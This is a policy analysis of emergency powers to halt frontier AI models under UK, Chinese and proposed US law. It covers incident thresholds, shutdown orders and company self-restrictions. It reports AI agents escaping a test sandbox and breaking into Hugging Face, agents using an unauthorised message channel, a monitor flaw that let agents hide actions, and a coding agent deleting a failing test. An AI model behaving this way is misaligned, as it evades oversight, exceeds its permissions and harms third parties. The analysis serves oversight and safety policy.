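Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, British ministers could probably order a data centre in Britain to switch off a model if the threat was grave, the need was urgent and existing laws were too slow or too weak. But the Act was not designed for AI, and the government did not use it even during the COVID-19 pandemic. A minister would have to draft the order during the crisis, and the operator would have no equipment or training to carry it out. It is also unclear how the Act would apply to a near miss, when officials might want to pause a model without declaring a national emergency.

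### China's emergency system

China treats AI as a possible source of disaster. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and data security as areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". Two months later, President Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that the country should build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response in AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes both and concludes that Chinese authorities are taking catastrophic risks seriously.

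The plan brings AI into a system that already divides responsibilities and has practice in moving people and supplies quickly. The Emergency Response Law sets out four phases, in which officials and companies prevent and prepare for emergencies, monitor for warning signs, respond and rescue people, and recover and rebuild. During the response phase, the law lets governments restrict the use of equipment and stop business activities that could make some kinds of disaster worse. It does not mention AI models, but an official could plausibly apply this provision to a data centre.

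TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, has adapted the four phases to generative AI. It issued a draft in December 2024 and the final guidelines in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and cover AI-generated cyberattacks, tampering with models and hidden backdoors. They advise companies to prepare before an emergency, automatically monitor users' requests and the model's answers in real time, respond quickly to incidents, and review the response afterwards.

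These are guidelines. China's binding rules mostly apply before the public can use a model. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment. The assessment covers reliability, discrimination and whether the model upholds "core socialist values". Registration would help in an emergency because officials would know which company was responsible for a public model. They could probably also make a company withdraw a model without using emergency law, since the company needs their approval to operate it. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese rules are aimed mainly at harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes.

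Their proposal goes beyond current Chinese law. Regulators would require tests for catastrophic risks and make each leading developer maintain a frontier safety policy, committing it in advance to particular safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Some Chinese organisations have already written voluntary versions. A framework published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, sets "red lines" that can lead to limits on developing or releasing a model.

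Such policies would strengthen the prevention and monitoring phases. Zhang and colleagues compare their approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. They do not propose a new power to stop a model once the harm has begun, so the response phase still depends on a general disaster law and the regulators' control over who may offer a model.

### When a model runs in one country and does harm in another

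Suppose agents running in an American data centre attack hospitals in Germany. The Commission could order the developer to withdraw the model from the EU market, but this would cut off only European customers. The attacker might be a customer elsewhere, or there might be no customer at all. To stop the agents, the developer would have to act on its machines in the United States.

A foreign government can still put pressure on the developer. The AI Act requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there, which gives the Commission someone to send its demands to. A company with large European sales also has a strong reason to obey. The October amendment would give British ministers a similar reach on paper. Neither the EU nor the UK has much power over a company that sells nothing in its territory, or over an open-weight model that people have already copied.

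The country where a model runs has much more power over it than other countries do, and its decisions can hurt them. An American official can cut a British hospital off from a model, but a British minister cannot shut down an American data centre that is harming the hospital. The American order against Fable 5 came four days before the Commons debated the cyber security bill. In Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cited the order as evidence that foreign decisions could derail Britain's digital plans. She added that Amazon and Microsoft hold 70% to 80% of the public cloud market.

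Governments without that control have to persuade the one that has it, which requires sharing information quickly. The British bill's rules could make this harder outside the country's usual alliances. In October the government proposed limiting the sharing of information abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), so a warning to China would need another channel.

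After a summit between Trump and Xi, the US government said on 25 September 2026 that the United States and China would set up a line of communication for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned to hold their next exchange by November.

The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If agents escaped from an American company's tests and broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. Washington could use the channel to explain what had happened and which company was responsible, but only once it knew, and in July even OpenAI took a week to find out. The channel also does not let China order an American company to stop a model. Beijing could ask Washington to intervene, but Washington would need the power to do so under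 US law.

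## What would count as an emergency, and who would declare it?

Members of Congress have proposed several versions of emergency powers over frontier AI. The proposals differ on how bad things must get before an official can use the powers, and on which official decides.

### The proposals before Congress

Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would give the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the Secretary would act through the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

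The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would give the decision to the Secretary of Commerce. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July with four cosponsors, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July text, would require the Secretary to consult a new under secretary for AI security, but not to get the under secretary's agreement. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might not prevent another order like June's export order, since Lutnick cited the danger of foreign military use, not a catastrophe.

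Trahan published an outline of a revised bill on 19 November. The July bill would stop states from adding their own rules on developers' transparency, audits and incident reports, but the revision would let stronger state laws stand, Broadband Breakfast reported. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted the revised bill among three serious proposals. Obernolte had not formally joined it, though Trahan said they were still talking. The revision may also change the July bill's definitions of an emergency.

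Anthropic has drafted a bill, the AEGIS Act, and shared it with members of Congress. It was still a private draft in early November, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one. Anthropic has a stake in that design because no judge approved the June order against its models.

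The SAFE AI Act also relies on the Commerce Secretary. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline on 19 November and had a discussion draft by 4 December. Jacobs says in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the government could stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The bill would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. It is unrelated to the Senate bill with the same short name, listed in AIP's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026* (2026).

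Some bills would restrict models without waiting for an emergency. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause the development of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working on a further draft that would override state laws.

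None of these is law, but the next Congress may be friendlier. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lieu will also join the House leadership. However, those majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and in September President Trump dismissed AI leaders' calls for a slowdown.

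### Harm, behaviour and forecasts

Lawmakers can define an emergency by the harm done, by a model's behaviour or by a forecast of risk. Under a harm test, an official waits until people have died or lost property. Under a behaviour test, the official can act once a model has done something alarming, such as hiding its actions from a monitor, even if it has hurt no one. A forecast test requires the official to judge that serious harm is likely and imminent enough to justify acting.

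| Proposal | Who decides | What would count as an emergency | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Any of these, outside structured testing: interference with a lawful shutdown instruction; concealment by the model from a monitoring or shutdown system; loss of control; unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | Behaviour or harm |
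| FRONTIER Act, July text | Secretary of Commerce | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Forecast |
| Anthropic's draft, as Baker Botts describes it | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | A foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Forecast |
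| SAFE AI Act, as Sara Jacobs's office describes it | Secretary of Commerce | A serious and immediate danger | Forecast |

The broadest trigger in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is loss of control, which means that a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's four examples are a model disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, changing its safety restrictions without permission, undermining a monitoring or shutdown system, and gaining access to its own weights. The definition is not limited to these examples and has no minimum level of harm. Read literally, it would cover a coding agent that is asked to fix a bug and instead deletes the test that reveals it. Homeland Security would be very unlikely to act on such an event, and any order would have to be proportionate. But the developer would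 still have to report it within 15 days, and a large developer might see thousands of similar events.

The Kill Switch Act is weaker against deliberate misuse. If a terrorist persuaded a model to help design a pathogen, the model would be doing what its user asked, so the behaviour triggers might not apply. The harm trigger would apply only after ten people had died or the damage had reached $100 million. Because Homeland Security must determine that an incident "has occurred", intelligence about a planned attack would not be enough. The department could make developers keep the ability to suspend a risky account, but the bill does not clearly let it order the suspension before an incident.

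FRONTIER covers misuse directly. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it is foreseeable and material, and the harm comes from one of three kinds of event. A model might provide assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that goes beyond what is publicly available. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user. The shorter list in Anthropic's draft covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control.

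FRONTIER defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this describes the risk rather than the harm, which could be years away. A model that might help someone build a weapon in 2029 arguably carries a foreseeable risk today. The bill also sets no minimum probability. One Secretary could decide that a 1% chance of a billion-dollar disaster was "material", while another might require 50%. A court would probably expect more urgency than the definition requires, but the Secretary would still have wide discretion.

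The threshold also applies to each incident separately. If agents broke into 1,000 small firms and cost each $2 million, the damage would total $2 billion, but the developer could argue that these were 1,000 separate incidents, each far below the threshold. A fall in share prices would not count, because the bill excludes it from property damage.

### Which models the bills cover

The Kill Switch Act covers a system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, the company offers it to outside users, and the company earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means one particular model, a model released this year would have earned nothing last year, so the bill would not cover it while its behaviour was least familiar. Homeland Security could fix this, because the bill requires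 it to update the definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after that.

FRONTIER's emergency power applies to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its developer earns. It also covers models that a company is still developing or uses only internally. Covering these models is probably the most important difference between the two bills, because a laboratory can have a very capable model for months before it sells access to anyone.

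### The Hugging Face break-in under each test

Suppose all four proposals had been law in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. The agents' conduct fits the Kill Switch Act's description of loss of control, because OpenAI did not intend them to attack a real company. Concealment is less certain. The agents used a message channel they were not supposed to have, but that is not the same as hiding from a monitor. The published accounts do not describe the agents resisting a shutdown instruction, and the damage was far below the harm threshold.

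The testing exclusion would probably have prevented an order anyway. It covers red-teaming (attacking a system or provoking bad behaviour to find its weaknesses) and "other structured testing", and OpenAI was certainly running a structured test. Homeland Security could argue that the test legally ended when the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment" and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so that limit may not apply to it. The research model would have been outside the bill even without the exclusion, because OpenAI had never offered it to customers.

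The exclusion makes sense because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and they would have a reason to test less if each episode could lead to a federal order. But Congress could protect testing with a narrower exclusion, limited to events that stay inside the test environment. An attack on another company's servers would then count even if it began in a test.

FRONTIER's emergency power has no testing exclusion, and the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But the damage was far below $1 billion, so the Commerce Secretary would have had to argue that the same model could foreseeably do far worse if it kept running. That argument was plausible on 21 July, because OpenAI had not yet stopped all use of the model. It would still have been a forecast about a model that very few people outside OpenAI knew anything about.

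Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have needed to persuade a judge of much the same thing. The break-in was both a cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control, so the only dispute would have been over the size and timing of the risk. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories has caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors clearly have incidents like this in mind, since Jacobs complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Her phrase "serious and immediate danger" would fit an attack in progress, but the agents had been out of Hugging Face for a week by the time OpenAI knew they were responsible.

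### The same conduct by a public model

Suppose instead that a customer had been using a publicly available model for an ordinary software project, and the model's agents had broken into Hugging Face in the same way and done the same damage. The Kill Switch Act's exclusion would not apply, because no one was testing the model. If the developer met the revenue test, Homeland Security could declare a loss of control as soon as it learned of the break-in, without showing that anyone was likely to die.

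Under FRONTIER, the Secretary would still have to forecast more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Public release would make the forecast easier to defend, because thousands of customers might be running similar agents, some of them connected to hospitals or banks. But the Secretary would need to explain how one incident could become so large.

Under the Kill Switch Act, the same conduct would probably not count as an emergency if the model is not public, but almost certainly would if it is. Under FRONTIER, it is arguable in both cases. I expect most victims would find the Kill Switch Act's result strange.

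### False alarms and late alarms

A harm test produces very few false alarms because officials can count deaths and add up losses, but it is met only after serious harm has occurred. Even the Kill Switch Act's lower threshold requires ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and a fast cyberattack could exceed that before anyone had finished adding up the harm.

Behaviour tests can work much earlier, but worrying behaviour is far more common than catastrophe. Suppose developers report 1,000 episodes in a year, two of which would lead to catastrophe if nobody intervened. Even if officials recognise both and wrongly declare an emergency in only 5% of the others, they will declare about 52 emergencies, about 50 of them needlessly. The real numbers are unknown, but only a small share of declarations will be justified whenever true emergencies are rare.

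The harm from those 50 mistakes depends on what the official orders in response. Suspending one account for an afternoon over a false alarm does little harm, but shutting down a model that hospitals use could lead to deaths. The Kill Switch Act deals with this by requiring a proportionate response, so a low trigger should usually lead to a mild order. This combination is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the Secretary's restraint, because the same low trigger also permits a full shutdown.

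Forecasts can be wrong in either direction, and the mistakes are hard to prove afterwards. If an official halts a model and nothing happens, the official can say the order worked. The June export order was based on a forecast of this kind. A cautious official may make the opposite mistake and wait for more evidence until the predicted harm has already happened.

### What an official would need to know

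To declare an emergency, an official needs to know which model is responsible, who controls it and whether it is still running. For a loss of control, the official also needs evidence of what the developer or operator intended, such as the agent's instructions and its record of actions. Declaring an emergency based on a forecast requires more evidence, including tests of the model's abilities and some account of what it can reach. The developer holds most of this evidence.

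The Kill Switch Act lets Homeland Security demand documents and testimony, but developers have 15 days to report an incident. OpenAI connected the July attack to its own agents on 20 July, so a report would have been due on 4 August, after the company had shut down the last known copy. The department would have learned of the incident sooner from OpenAI's public statement.

FRONTIER requires faster reporting. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, and must tell law enforcement within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July, though it might have fallen in early June because staff had seen agents online in late May. FRONTIER counts loss of control as a critical safety incident but does not define the term,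 so OpenAI could have argued that a few agents online did not qualify.

The other kinds are unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The LessWrong post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act* points out that most of these require no harm, but the government can act only on large events. Under FRONTIER, officials could therefore receive a clear warning but have no emergency power until they could connect it to a possible catastrophe.

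### The verifier's 72 hours

FRONTIER relies partly on independent verification organisations to make that connection. These are licensed outside bodies that check developers' safety practices. Every developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire one. If the verifier determines that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office describes this referral as mandatory. The Secretary must consider an emergency order but does not have to issue one. Anthropic's draft similarly requires outside evaluators to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours.

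The 72 hours begin when the verifier reaches its conclusion, not when the evidence first appears. A verifier could spend three weeks studying an odd pattern in a model's logs without missing the deadline. The rule would stop a verifier from withholding a conclusion, but it would do less to prevent a slow investigation.

Verifiers would have reasons to refer risks too late or too early. They depend for business on the companies they examine, which could make them slow to call a risk imminent. But a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had already identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction. An early referral would therefore be safer for its business. Smaller developers would not need a verifier, so the Secretary would have to learn about their models some other way.

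Once a referral arrives, the Secretary must normally make a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. If Commerce has published methods for assessing the risk, its staff must apply them first. In an urgent case, the Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, before the finding or the technical assessment is ready. I think this is right for a real emergency, although it means that the fastest orders will rest on the least evidence.

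The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, which should give officials better evidence than a report from outside. But Hashim and colleagues point out that the emergency power would take effect almost immediately, while most of the bill's other measures would wait 18 months. If the evaluators are among the delayed measures, the Commerce Secretary could have the power to halt models during those months without the people best placed to say when to use it.

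### Incidents as broken promises

In *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats to national security posed by AI systems* (2025), Alejandro Ortega suggested that developers should write a security case before deploying a frontier model. A security case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the model does not pose a serious threat to national security. Any event that weakens a claim in that case would count as an incident, so dangerous behaviours would not have to be listed in advance.

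Ortega had deployed models in mind, but the idea also applies easily to OpenAI's test. A security case for the test would surely have claimed that the agents could not reach the internet or communicate with one another. Staff saw agents doing both in late May, which would have proved those claims false. That would have counted as an incident about six weeks before the break-in, without anyone having to count losses, guess at the agents' goals or estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

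The weakness is that developers write the claims. A company that promised only to "take reasonable steps to limit internet access" would rarely have an incident under this definition, even if its sandbox leaked badly. Someone independent would have to reject vague cases before the test or release went ahead. Even with good cases, many incidents would be trivial, because a claim can be slightly wrong without endangering anyone.

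For that reason the definition works better as a reason to report and investigate than as a reason to shut a model down. FRONTIER already has a similar rule. If new information shows that a verifier's earlier approval of a developer's safeguards is no longer valid, the verifier must send a new report to Commerce and the developer within seven days, and say whether the problem threatens an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress could combine the definition with this rule by requiring specific security cases and making a verifier investigate whenever a claim in one fails. Officials would then learn about a problem such as a leaking sandbox while a small correction could still fix it.

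## What could a developer be ordered to do, and would it work?

The smallest order might be to close one customer's account, and the largest is to stop every copy of a model. The options in between differ in how much harm they stop and how many users they hurt. Developers can already take some of these steps voluntarily, but an emergency law would let an official require them and could make companies prepare.

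### From one account to every copy

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what a developer could do about a dangerous model already in use, drawing on how cybersecurity teams handle break-ins. The measures limit who can use the model, how often they can use it, what it can do and what it may be used for, with shutdown as the most drastic option. The table puts the main options roughly in order of severity.

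| Restriction | What it stops | What it costs users | What the developer needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an account or a pattern of use | Harm from known users, or from requests that resemble known harmful ones | Blocked users lose the service, some of them by mistake | Identity checks, and a way to spot linked accounts and similar requests |
| Slow inference | Harm that depends on speed or a large number of requests | Longer waits, and agents that miss deadlines | Adjustable limits and a list of essential customers to exempt |
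| Cut compute | Part of the model's total output | Queues and failed requests | A way to reserve the remaining chips for essential customers |
| Disable a capability | One dangerous function, such as running code | Products that need the function stop working | Separate controls for each tool, and tested filters |
| Return to an earlier version | Faults that came with the newer version | Weaker results, and software that may not work with the old version | A working older version, checked for the same fault |
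| Suspend the model | All use for a limited time | Everyone loses the service until it returns | Backup systems for customers and a plan for restarting |
| Shut the model down | Every copy the developer controls | Everyone loses the service, perhaps permanently | A complete list of copies and control over all of them |

Slowing inference limits how fast each user gets answers, whereas cutting compute leaves all users to share fewer chips.

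The ordering of these measures is only approximate. Blocking a single account could do more damage than turning off web browsing for everyone if the account belongs to a software company with a million customers. O'Brien and colleagues call the measures a toolbox and expect developers to combine them.

Limits on speed and volume are suited to preventing harms that need many requests. In a hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer raises the number of requests customers can make each hour, which makes a new kind of agent practical, and people use these agents to destabilise a small country's government. The developer then reimposes a limit on everyone except pre-approved essential customers, such as emergency services. But a limit would do little against someone who needs only one answer, such as the design of a pathogen. The developer would have to block that answer before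 the user saw it.

A developer can quickly disable a capability that depends on a separate tool, such as a web browser. Dangerous knowledge is harder to remove because it is spread through the model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues point out that training a model on human feedback can steer it away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to produce them. Filters also leave that ability in place, and they block some harmless requests, as Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 did.

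Returning to an earlier version works only if that version does not have the same fault. In another invented case, a model hijacks other customers' requests to get more computing power. The developer shuts it down and refuses to bring back any older model until it knows whether that model would do the same. A hospital that had planned to fall back on the older model would need another backup.

### What has to exist before the order

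In the hijacking case, about 15% of customers' requests get unrelated answers between 1 and 2 a.m. When users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a small group of essential customers. By 5 a.m. the security team has worked out that someone or something has hacked the system. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader follows a written plan and shuts the model down on her own authority.

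That response would be very hard to improvise. Somebody first had to choose the 3% limit, decide which customers were essential and give a night-shift manager the power to stop the company's main product. O'Brien and colleagues compare this shared authority to the cord that any Toyota line worker can pull to stop the production line.

A company whose contracts promise near-constant service may feel pressure to bring back a model before it is safe. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that these contracts include an exception for emergencies and a clause that allows the developer to restrict the model. They also want developers and essential customers to agree in advance on a backup, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

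The AI Kill Switch Act would turn part of this advice into a legal duty. The U.S. House text would require a company to keep the technical ability to stop inference, end users' access, suspend a risky account or pattern of use, and shut the model down. Homeland Security would have 90 days after the bill became law to issue the rule.

Companies might not have to be able to take measures short of a shutdown. The Secretary must consider requiring them to be able to slow the model, cut its compute, disable a capability or move services to a backup or earlier version, but could leave all of these out of the rule. Anadolu Agency overstated the bill's guarantees when it reported that companies would have to be able to cut compute and disable capabilities. In an emergency, the Secretary could still order any proportionate action, but the company might have no way to carry it out. For example, an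 official who wanted to halve a model's speed might have to choose between leaving it at full speed and shutting it down.

The bill also does not expressly require companies to test the switch, whereas the British amendment would have required data centres to hold regular exercises. Homeland Security could probably add tests to its rule. The department would have to publish voluntary standards for shutting models down, but not until 180 days after the bill became law, so companies might have to build the switch about three months before seeing the standards.

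Developers may have plenty of time to prepare for a law requiring kill switches. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan support for the requirement but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain, because different parties will control Congress and the White House.

### One order, hour by hour

This example assumes that the Kill Switch Act is law and that a company called Northgate sells access to a popular model. One morning, a software firm asks agents running on the model to finish a programming project, and the agents start breaking into other companies' servers to get what they need. The bill requires a company to act on an order "as soon as practicable" but sets no deadline in hours, so the times below are guesses.

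At 9 a.m., Northgate tells the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency what it has seen. The agents' instructions show that nobody asked them to attack anyone. The Homeland Security Secretary consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. At 11 a.m., the Homeland Security Secretary formally finds that Northgate's model has caused a loss-of-control incident.

The order arrives half an hour later. Northgate must immediately suspend the software firm's account and any others behaving the same way. It must also stop all inference at 6 p.m. unless it can show that no more of these agents are running. Homeland Security cannot shut anything off itself, so Northgate's engineers carry out the order. They block 40 accounts by noon.

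Next the engineers save the evidence. The bill requires the company to preserve the weights and the telemetry, the automatic record of what the system has been doing. Shutting down quickly can destroy evidence because a computer loses whatever is in its working memory when the power goes off, so the engineers disconnect the affected machines from the network and copy their memory before turning them off.

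At 1 p.m., Northgate starts telling customers about the order and how it may affect them, as the bill requires where practicable. O'Brien and colleagues suggest contacting safety-critical customers first, but Northgate knows only its direct customers. A hospital may use the model through another company's scheduling software, so its staff may not hear about the order until the software stops working.

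Northgate spends the afternoon moving critical services elsewhere. A hospital network switches to an earlier version of the model, but two ambulance services have no backup and ask for more time. The bill does not list this transfer among the steps a company must take after an order, so it depends on what Northgate and its customers have prepared. At 5 p.m., engineers find more of the rogue agents on a second cloud provider's machines. The Secretary keeps the 6 p.m. deadline but exempts the ambulance services, and Northgate stops inference for everyone else.

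By 8 p.m., Northgate has checked both cloud providers and confirms that it has carried out the order. Federal inspectors must then verify this, for example by examining telemetry or visiting the data centres. Even an honest confirmation can be wrong, as OpenAI learned in July when it found the saved version that its first sweep had missed.

Northgate could have blocked the software firm's account at 9 a.m. without waiting for the government. An order is more useful when a company hesitates, fears that customers will sue over the interruption, or disagrees with the government about whether the remaining agents are dangerous enough to justify stopping everyone else.

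### The harm a shutdown could do

Companies have withdrawn AI models within days when few people depended on them. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as customers build more products on them. They warn that a sudden shutdown could cause deaths or serious economic damage in some industries.

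The harm a shutdown does to a hospital depends on what the model does there. If it drafts letters, doctors will have to write their own for a while. If it sorts incoming scans by urgency, staff may have to read them in the order they arrive, and a patient with a brain bleed could wait behind dozens of routine cases. The danger would be greater if the hospital had cut the staff who used to sort them.

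After a shutdown, a bank that used the model to check payments for fraud would have to let more suspicious payments through or delay legitimate ones. If hundreds of banks switched to the same rival model at once, that model might slow down or fail too. Shutting down one company's model could therefore disrupt services that had never used it.

A shutdown could leave computer defenders without their tools while attackers kept theirs, which was a serious problem with the June export order. It could also stop agents in the middle of a job. An agent moving a company's customer records to a new database, for example, could leave half of them in each place.

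Keeping essential customers connected reduces these harms, but it can expose those customers to the danger. In the overnight case, the exempted customers kept getting unrelated answers to about 15% of their requests. In another invented case, a company considers keeping trusted customers connected during an attack but concludes that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. An exemption makes sense when the problem is a few bad users, but a hospital may be safer without a model that is giving wrong answers.

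The Kill Switch Act only partly addresses the harm a shutdown order might itself do. The Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rule on shutdown capabilities. But the section on emergency orders requires action proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident and does not mention harm from the order. A careful Secretary would weigh that harm anyway, though Congress could easily require it.

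### Accidents and adversaries

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes using a drastic measure only when the incident is doing roughly as much damage as the measure would. The paper covers incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It divides the recoverable ones into accidents, in which systems interact in ways nobody intended, and adversarial incidents, in which an AI deliberately undermines human control.

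For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers. These are automatic controls, like those on stock exchanges, that stop a process when it passes a set limit and allow a quick restart. If hundreds of trading agents are reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, disconnecting them should end the problem. He also wants the breakers designed so that a broken one disconnects the system.

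For adversarial incidents, he recommends planned escalation, because an adversary can adapt to the response. Officials would start with measures such as closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. If those failed, they could shut down networks and data centres, and in the worst case parts of the power grid. They would keep each measure in place until they had verified that it was safe to lift. Researchers have documented AI models resisting shutdown in experiments, so an off switch should not depend on the model's cooperation.

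The Hugging Face break-in was far too small to meet Gruetzemacher's definition, but it shows how hard it can be to tell an accident from an adversary. The agents' unplanned message board looks like an accident, but some agents knowingly joined an attack outside their task, which looks more like an adversary. METR's investigators had six days to study the agents' reasoning, while OpenAI's staff now have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm.

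Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of his framework. He acknowledges that telling the kinds of incident apart matters a great deal in practice, and that the distinction between circuit breakers and escalation is underdeveloped. Someone using the framework might therefore have to choose a response before knowing which kind of incident they face.

Planned escalation may also be too slow to stop an escaped AI. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable AI escapes and before it makes backup copies. Officials who used that period for closer monitoring could lose their best chance to contain it. His sequence of steps comes from nuclear strategy, where a small step can give the other side time to back down. He says his version is more about keeping each step proportionate and properly authorized, but authorizing each step still takes time.

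The distinction is more useful for deciding how to restart. In either kind of incident, the developer should quickly stop the agents it can identify. If they were caught in an accidental loop, engineers can break the connection and restore the service. If they may have been working against their developer, restoring the service quickly could give them another chance to do so. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" after a circuit breaker trips. That would be sensible whenever the cause is uncertain.

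This would not justify automatic shutdowns of a national network or power grid, because a shutdown triggered by a false alarm would itself be a disaster. Gruetzemacher reserves the most extreme measures for threats verified with very high confidence, and requires that the measures be approved at the highest political level.

### What companies did without an order

OpenAI restricted its own models several times in 2026. The first was a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which a limited number of staff were using. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had missed, so the company suspended access.

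OpenAI then built new tests from these failures and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows sequences of actions, since each action can look harmless on its own. The monitor can pause one session and prompt the user to check it, which is a smaller interruption than any in the table. OpenAI replayed some of the earlier tasks and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. It judged everything they missed to be minor and restored limited access.

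OpenAI wrote on 20 July that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since then. On the same day, its staff traced the Hugging Face attack to the company's own agents. The statement was about the restored model, so the attack did not necessarily contradict it. But OpenAI later acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered all training and inference runs that used tools.

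After the attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code and then reviewed each workload separately. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August, many workloads involving its next model, Astra, were still on hold. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored.

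Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic took a different position in August, saying its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model reached the internet through a configuration error. This time it stopped training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says the company improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming training and internal inference on 1 October. It had also asked teams of agents to try to break out of its research environments, and it fixed the flaws that some of them used to reach the live internet.

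Outside researchers at METR and Redwood Research also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. They found it during a pilot review earlier in the year and disclosed it on 22 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

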